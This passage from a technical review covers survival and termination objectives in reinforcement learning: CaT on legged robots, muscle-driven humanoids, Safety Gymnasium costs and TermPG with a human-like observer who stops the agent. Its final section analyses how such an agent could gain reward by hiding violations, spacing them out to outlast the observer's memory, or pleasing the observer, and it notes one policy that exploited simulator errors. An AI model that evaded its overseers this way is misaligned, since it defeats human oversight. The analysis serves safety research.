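It does if the rescaled curve is exactly $e^{-g/\bar c}$ for some constant $\bar c$. The expected cost is then $\bar c$, and the survival probability is

$$\frac{1}{1+\lambda\bar c}.$$

The expected cost is then at most $d$ exactly when the survival probability is at least $1/(1+\lambda d)$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a cost limit of 10 corresponds to a minimum survival probability of 0.5.

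The curve must start at the right height as well as have an exponential shape. Suppose that violations have occurred by step $K$ in only 20% of runs, and that the total in those runs has an exponential distribution with a mean of 50. The expected cost is again 10, but the survival probability is $0.8 + 0.2/6 = 0.83$ instead of 0.5. The profile also depends on the policy, so a good match for one policy does not show that the two criteria will agree about the policy that training produces.

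## What agents trained on survival objectives do

The main experiments with these objectives train walking robots. The reward usually ends when the robot exceeds a limit, such as the maximum torque at a joint, rather than when it falls. Researchers therefore mostly measure how often an agent exceeds its limits. Episodes in the walking simulations typically last 10 to 25 seconds, so the results give little direct evidence about time to failure over long operation.

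### Stopping reward at the first violation

An *early-terminated decision process* is a Markov decision process in which all reward stops as soon as the agent violates a constraint. Any standard algorithm can then train the agent without handling the constraint separately. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) states that the optimal policy and values are the same as those of the constrained problem. *CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) states that this works only if the lowest reward is high enough, which a designer can ensure by adding a constant, in effect a survival bonus, to every reward.

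Stopping an agent's reward at its first violation makes learning harder, because the agent learns from only a small part of the state space. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* adds context models to counter this and reports higher final returns and lower constraint costs on several safety benchmarks.

Chane-Sane and colleagues found that a simulated four-legged robot learning to walk on flat ground earned zero reward under strict termination. The robot, Solo-12, is light and has 12 joints, whose motors should not apply more than 3 newton-metres of torque. Its designers also limited joint speeds, contact forces, posture and other quantities, for a total of more than 60 constraints.

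They explain that an untrained robot always violates at least one constraint. If each of 60 constraints held independently 90% of the time, all of them would hold in only 0.2% of steps. Nearly every action then earns nothing, so the algorithm cannot distinguish slightly better actions from slightly worse ones. The policy that maximizes the objective may be the desired one, but the agent gets no signal that leads towards it.

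### Constraints as Terminations

Constraints as Terminations (CaT), the method that Chane-Sane and colleagues propose, makes the chance of termination depend on the size of the violation. Let $c_i^+$ be the amount by which the robot exceeds limit $i$, or zero if it stays within the limit. The termination probability is

$$\delta = \max_i\ p_i^{\max}\,\min\!\left(\frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}},\,1\right),$$

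where $c_i^{\max}$ is a running average of the largest recent violations of that limit, and $p_i^{\max}$ is the highest termination probability the designer allows for it.

Suppose that a joint applies 3.5 newton-metres, which is 0.5 above its limit, that the running average of the largest excesses is 2, and that $p^{\max}$ is 0.25. Then $\delta = 0.25 \times 0.25 = 0.0625$, so the robot keeps 94% of the reward from this step and from all later ones. A smaller excess would remove less reward, which gives the algorithm a direction in which to adjust the robot's behaviour.

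The method adds only a few lines of code to *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a widely used algorithm that improves a policy in small steps from fresh runs. After each batch of simulated runs, the program computes $\delta$ for every step and multiplies that step's reward by $1-\delta$. It then gives PPO $\delta$ in place of the usual yes-or-no signal that an episode has ended. (One sentence in the paper gives the factor as $\delta$, which would reward the robot only for violations, but the printed algorithm has $1-\delta$.) The simulation keeps running after a violation, so the robot can practise recovering.

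This is a continuation probability of $1-\delta$, but the rule that sets it changes during training. If the robot improves until the running average falls from 2 to 0.5, the same excess of 0.5 ends the episode with probability 25% instead of 6.25%. The signal stays informative, but the agent does not maximise one fixed survival probability throughout training. Chane-Sane and colleagues also raise $p^{\max}$ from 0.05 to 0.25 during training for most limits. For collisions of the body or knees and for excessive foot forces, $p^{\max}$ is 1 from the start.

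On flat ground in simulation, policies trained with CaT earned an average total reward of 682.9 and exceeded the torque limit at one or more joints 0.5% of the time. Policies trained with N-P3O, which penalises violations inside PPO's update, earned 593.2 and exceeded the limit 8% of the time. Both results are averages over four training runs that differ only in their random seeds.

The researchers reconstructed N-P3O from three earlier papers and do not describe tuning its penalty. They also turned two of its constraints into rewards because it struggled to converge otherwise, so N-P3O and CaT solved slightly different problems. The comparison with strict termination is cleaner. A version of CaT with $p^{\max} = 1$ for every limit also earned zero, so a graded signal is not enough if the termination probabilities are too high early in training.

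Chane-Sane and colleagues then tested policies on the real robot, with 40 attempts at each of four obstacles. The robot succeeded in 79.4% of attempts and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. Like the idle robot in the earlier example, it often stayed off a staircase that it had to climb sideways, and it succeeded there in only 42.5% of attempts.

In a second version, following the commanded speed was also a constraint, so standing still counted as a violation. Success on the sideways stairs doubled to 85%, and the overall success rate rose to 90.6%. This change reduced idleness but increased violations of the other limits, and the robot exceeded its torque limit 1.7% of the time. The tests on the real robot did not include a penalty-based method.

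### Later robots and a direct test against penalties

*SoloParkour* (Chane-Sane, Amigo and colleagues, 2024) extended CaT to a robot that sees through a depth camera. The researchers first trained a policy using exact terrain data, then trained a second policy to act from camera images, partly by reusing recorded experience from the first. This reuse required adapting CaT to *off-policy* learning, which means learning from runs that another policy produced. The real Solo-12 robot climbed obstacles 1.5 times its own height. The researchers found constraints easier to tune than penalties and crucial for the move to the real robot. However, their comparisons of distance travelled mostly concern ways of learning from images.

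*LoComposition* (Kordos, Franz and colleagues, 2026) compared termination with penalties more directly, on the Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot. One version used CaT only for physical limits, added a penalty on mechanical power, and did not specify the timing of the robot's steps. Another version replaced the terminations with a penalty proportional to each violation and left the rest unchanged. The table gives the share of time over the limit in simulation, for whichever joint and limit had the highest share. The cost of transport is the energy used per unit of weight and distance.

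| Treatment of limits during training | Seeds | Time over the worst limit | Cost of transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminations (CaT) | 12 | 0.50% | 0.28 |
| Penalties, best of three weights | 3 | 1.9% | 0.34 |
| Standard reward with many weighted terms | 12 | 13.3% | 0.64 |
| No limits | 12 | 53.4% | 1.53 |

The standard reward is a weak comparison because it encourages compliance only indirectly. The penalty version is the fairest test, but Kordos and colleagues did not tune it enough to make the gap convincing. They tried weights of 0.1, 10 and 50, and only 10 produced a stable trot.

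The penalty as defined also multiplies every violation by the same weight, whatever its units, so exceeding the acceleration limit of 800 radians per second squared by 10% incurs 40 times the penalty for exceeding the torque limit of 20 newton-metres by 10%. CaT avoids this by dividing each violation by its recent maximum. This difference in scaling may help explain why the robot trained with the penalty exceeded its torque limit about 15 times as often as the one trained with CaT. Testing a penalty scaled the same way as CaT would show how much of the advantage comes from termination.

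The researchers, none of whom belongs to the group that invented CaT, rebuilt that group's full formulation, including its rules for step timing. Their agent spent 0.9% of the time over the limit it violated most, which supports the claim that CaT keeps violations rare in simulation. Three of the researchers also worked on the decision-horizon experiments described below.

Low violation rates in simulation did not always carry over to hardware. A policy trained with CaT but without the power penalty exceeded its worst limit 0.86% of the time in simulation. On the real robot, the rate was 0.7% on flat ground but 14% and 15.7% on two obstacle courses, where the robot succeeded in three of ten attempts. With the power penalty, the rates on the same courses were 1.2% and 0.9%, and the robot succeeded in nine of ten attempts.

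Kordos and colleagues suggest that the first policy's bounding gait, which left all four feet off the ground about a quarter of the time, made it sensitive to timing errors. A simulated control delay of 20 milliseconds raised its speed error from 0.17 to 0.47 metres per second, and the other policy's from 0.19 to 0.26. A survival objective accounts only for the disturbances that occur in training, so a policy can score well on it and still be fragile.

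### Humanoids driven by muscles

Milosevic and colleagues tested their stochastic decision horizons on three simulated humanoids with 18, 22 and 90 muscles. The reward was 1 minus muscle effort. Walking too slowly or too fast, striking the ground too hard, straining a joint or using too many muscles at once lowered the continuation probability. They compared their algorithm VT-MPO with *Effort Weight Adaptation* (EWA), which adjusts the effort penalty during training.

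The main measure was *gait match*, a score from 0 to 100 for agreement with recordings of healthy people walking. On the 90-muscle model, VT-MPO's best average score was 62.9, reached after 21 million simulated steps, and EWA's was 64.6, reached after 90 million. On the two smaller models, the scores differed by less than one point.

Each score is the best of about 500 evaluations during training, with three seeds. Picking the best tends to favour a method whose results fluctuate more, as EWA's did during training. Both methods' scores can also fall after their peak, because neither method trains on gait match. Milosevic and colleagues therefore warn against reading 21 million and 90 million as convergence times, and call the score a coarse indicator of realism.

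Milosevic and colleagues searched extensively for the limits that gave the highest gait match, and EWA's designers had tuned its weights for the same purpose. The evidence suggests that a fixed survival objective produces similar walking and makes training steadier, but it doesn't show that the walking is more realistic.

AS-SAC, the other algorithm, scored nearly 90 on the smallest model in successful runs but was less reliable. In a simpler test where speed was the only limit, it never learned to walk with 90 muscles in one of three seeds.

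### Training on survival alone

Milosevic and colleagues compared a mixed objective with survival alone on the 22-muscle model. One version of VT-MPO kept the reward of 1 minus effort, and the other chose its actions using a constant reward of 1, so that only survival counted. "Survival" here means that the agent is still receiving reward at a random end time drawn from a geometric distribution.

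The measured survival probability was 69.1% with the effort term and 68.3% without it, a difference within the variation between seeds. Without the effort term, the humanoid used more muscle effort and its average violation per step was 37% larger. The extra violation does not necessarily lower survival, because this criterion gives little weight to violations late in an episode. The constant 1 in the original reward already favours survival, which would explain why removing the effort term did not improve it. Penalising effort may also have led to gaits that stay within the limits. Milosevic and colleagues do not claim that either policy has the highest possible survival probability.

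The test also shows how much survival probability can differ from time to physical failure. Episodes lasted an average of 922 steps with the effort term and 935 without it, out of a maximum of 1,000 steps, or 25 seconds. If the hazard of an early end were constant, these averages would correspond to mean times to an early end of roughly two and a half minutes with the term and three minutes without it. An average close to the maximum can therefore look much better than it would in a longer test.

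The neural network that estimated survival probability during training gave about 60% for both versions, nine percentage points below the rates measured in simulation. An algorithm that adjusts the survival bonus to reach a required probability would rely on such an estimate, and this underestimate would make it overcautious.

Survival works better as the only objective when it is the whole task. In *Modeling Survival in model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Moazami and Doerschuk trained an agent to balance a pole on a moving cart without any model of reward. After each failure, the agent marked the last few states as dangerous, rating those closest to the failure as most dangerous. It then predicted the next state for each action and chose the action that led to the least dangerous one. It learned in fewer steps than several standard algorithms, but those algorithms did not use a predictive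 model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the survival objective.

### Meeting a limit on total cost

Safety Gymnasium is a set of simulated tasks in which an agent should keep its average total cost below 25 per episode. Milosevic and colleagues trained VT-MPO and AS-SAC on eight of these tasks, with five seeds each, to find where the survival criterion works as a substitute for such a limit. Four tasks penalise running too fast, and the others involve steering around a course. The table shows the average costs of both algorithms after one million steps, and those of MPO, the algorithm VT-MPO is based on, when trained without a cost limit.

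| Task | MPO, no limit | VT-MPO | AS-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 254 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 979 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Hopper | 410 | 0.2 | 3.5 |
| Humanoid | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| RacecarCircle | 10.8 | 7.3 | 22.6 |
| PointPush | 36.3 | 13.4 | 80.7 |
| PointGoal | 56.5 | 59.6 | 57.6 |
| CarButton | 250 | 303 | 311 |

VT-MPO met the cost limit on six tasks and AS-SAC on five. On Humanoid and RacecarCircle, unconstrained MPO also met it, so VT-MPO's success there is weak evidence that the survival objective helped. The clearest improvements were on Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper, where costs fell from hundreds to almost zero. On PointGoal and CarButton, both survival methods had slightly higher costs than unconstrained MPO.

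Longer training helped on PointGoal. After three million steps, AS-SAC had a cost of 23.3, just inside the limit, and a good reward of 18.1. VT-MPO's cost was 30.3. On CarButton, AS-SAC reduced its cost to 4.0, but its reward was −1.6, so it met the limit without accomplishing the task. VT-MPO still exceeded the limit, with a cost of 58.8.

Other constrained methods also did poorly on CarButton. Constrained policy optimisation, which is designed to keep expected cost below the limit at each update, had a cost of 41.0 and a reward of −0.8 after one million steps. Milosevic and colleagues took the competing methods' settings from their original publications, which had used the same tasks, rather than tuning all the methods with equal effort.

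When the strength $\lambda$ of the continuation rule was held constant, AS-SAC switched abruptly between two kinds of behaviour depending on the value chosen. On PointGoal, it had a reward of 26.9 and a cost of 45.7 with $\lambda = 0.005$, but a reward of −0.3 and a cost of 22.9 with $\lambda = 0.05$. On CarButton, it had a reward of 11.3 and a cost of 232 with $\lambda = 0.005$, and its reward was close to zero when $\lambda$ was at least ten times as large. Replacing a penalty with termination therefore does not remove the abrupt switching seen in the earlier robot example.

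Violation-depth profiles predicted some of the difficulty. An exponential profile has to start at 100 here for expected cost and survival to agree. Milosevic and colleagues used unconstrained agents to estimate starting values of about 81 on HalfCheetah and 77 on Ant, but only 21 on CarButton, although its profile was nearly exponential. Violations on PointGoal were too rare in these runs for a useful test. An agent may still happen to meet the limit even when the match is poor.

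### An observer who stops the agent

In these experiments, a formula known to the designer decides when reward stops. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, consider an outside observer who stops the agent for reasons it has to work out, such as a passenger who takes over from a self-driving car. Every action has a hidden cost, and the observer becomes more likely to intervene as the costs add up. The probability of a stop at step $h$ is

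$$\rho_h = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(b-\sum_{t=1}^{h} c(s_t,a_t)\big)},$$

where $b$ sets the observer's tolerance. With $b = 6$, the probability is 0.25% per step when the total cost is zero, 4.7% when it is 3 and 50% when it is 6.

The agent never sees the costs, but it learns from every step at which the observer could have stopped it but did not. Tennenholtz and colleagues estimate the costs with the kind of likelihood described earlier for unfinished tests. They prove that, with finitely many states, the error for each action shrinks as the agent tries that action more often. Learning is slow if the observer almost never or almost always intervenes, because one more mistake then barely changes the probability of a stop.

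The practical algorithm, TermPG, trains three neural networks to estimate the costs and uses the lowest estimate. This optimism encourages the agent to try actions whose costs are uncertain, which helps it learn but could be dangerous outside a simulation. TermPG includes the estimated total cost in the state given to the policy and uses the estimated chance of not being stopped as the discount factor.

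Tests of TermPG used a driving game in which the car earns reward by overtaking. In one version, the simulated passenger disliked collecting coins, but the car was not told this. In the other, a model imitated human passengers. It was built from 512 examples provided by five people, who watched recorded driving and marked where continual discomfort would make them stop the car. The table shows the average reward over five seeds for TermPG and for an ordinary algorithm, with and without a fixed penalty for being stopped.

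| Method | Coins to avoid | Model of human passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary algorithm | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Ordinary algorithm with a fixed penalty | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| TermPG | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| TermPG with a charge for estimated costs | 6.0 | 11.8 |

TermPG clearly beat the fixed penalty when the car had to avoid coins. With the model of human passengers, its lead of 0.9 was smaller than the standard deviation of either result. Subtracting the estimated costs from the agent's reward at every step gave the best result with the passenger model but removed most of the advantage in the coin task. The published comparison includes only one fixed-penalty result per task, so it does not show how sensitive that method is to the penalty's size.

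Replacing the survival-based discount factor with a constant lowered TermPG's reward from 8.7 to 6.9 with coins and from 8.3 to 5.9 with the model of human passengers. TermPG also beat the fixed penalty on four simplified Atari games, though by only 1.0 to 0.9 on one of them.

### Avoiding a stop without being safe

An agent trained in this way loses reward when the observer stops it, not when it does something unsafe. The two coincide only if the observer notices unsafe behaviour and responds to it. Suppose that a safe action earns 1 per step, an unsafe one earns 1.2, and $\gamma = 0.99$. Acting safely forever is worth 100. If the observer stops the agent with probability $d$ after each unsafe step, acting unsafely forever is worth

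$$\frac{1.2}{1-0.99(1-d)}.$$

This exceeds 100 when $d$ is below about 0.2%, meaning that fewer than one unsafe step in 500 leads to a stop. The agent then does better by being unsafe, and making its violations harder to notice would also increase its reward.

Under this model, an agent can avoid a stop in two other ways. In the driving game, the passenger forgets each cost after 30 of the car's decisions, so an agent that tracks its recent total can keep it low by spacing out its violations. Costs can also be negative, to represent behaviour that makes up for earlier mistakes, so an agent could offset a violation by pleasing the passenger. This is reasonable if the cost represents irritation, but not if it represents the risk of a crash.

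Tennenholtz and colleagues argue that avoiding termination does not conflict with maximising reward, because an agent that lasts longer can collect more reward. This explains why the agent tries to avoid being stopped, but not why avoiding a stop should make it safe. They also warn that the agent could learn incorrect or biased preferences, and that people might deliberately mislead it.

Whenever the agent is stopped, a designer could give it the reward it would otherwise have collected. The agent would then have no reason to avoid being stopped, but stops would no longer discourage unsafe behaviour. If the designer can measure the unsafe behaviour directly, a termination rule based on that measurement avoids this dilemma. CaT uses such a rule in simulation, where the program records every torque and the robot gains nothing by hiding a violation from an observer. The measurements could still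 omit something important, or the simulator could be wrong. For example, the Go2 policy trained without limits exploited errors in the simulator to cross rough terrain.

The main results for TermPG are measured in reward, which can rise either because the agent behaves better or because it gets stopped less often for the same behaviour. In the coin version of the driving game, coins collected per kilometre would distinguish these two causes.
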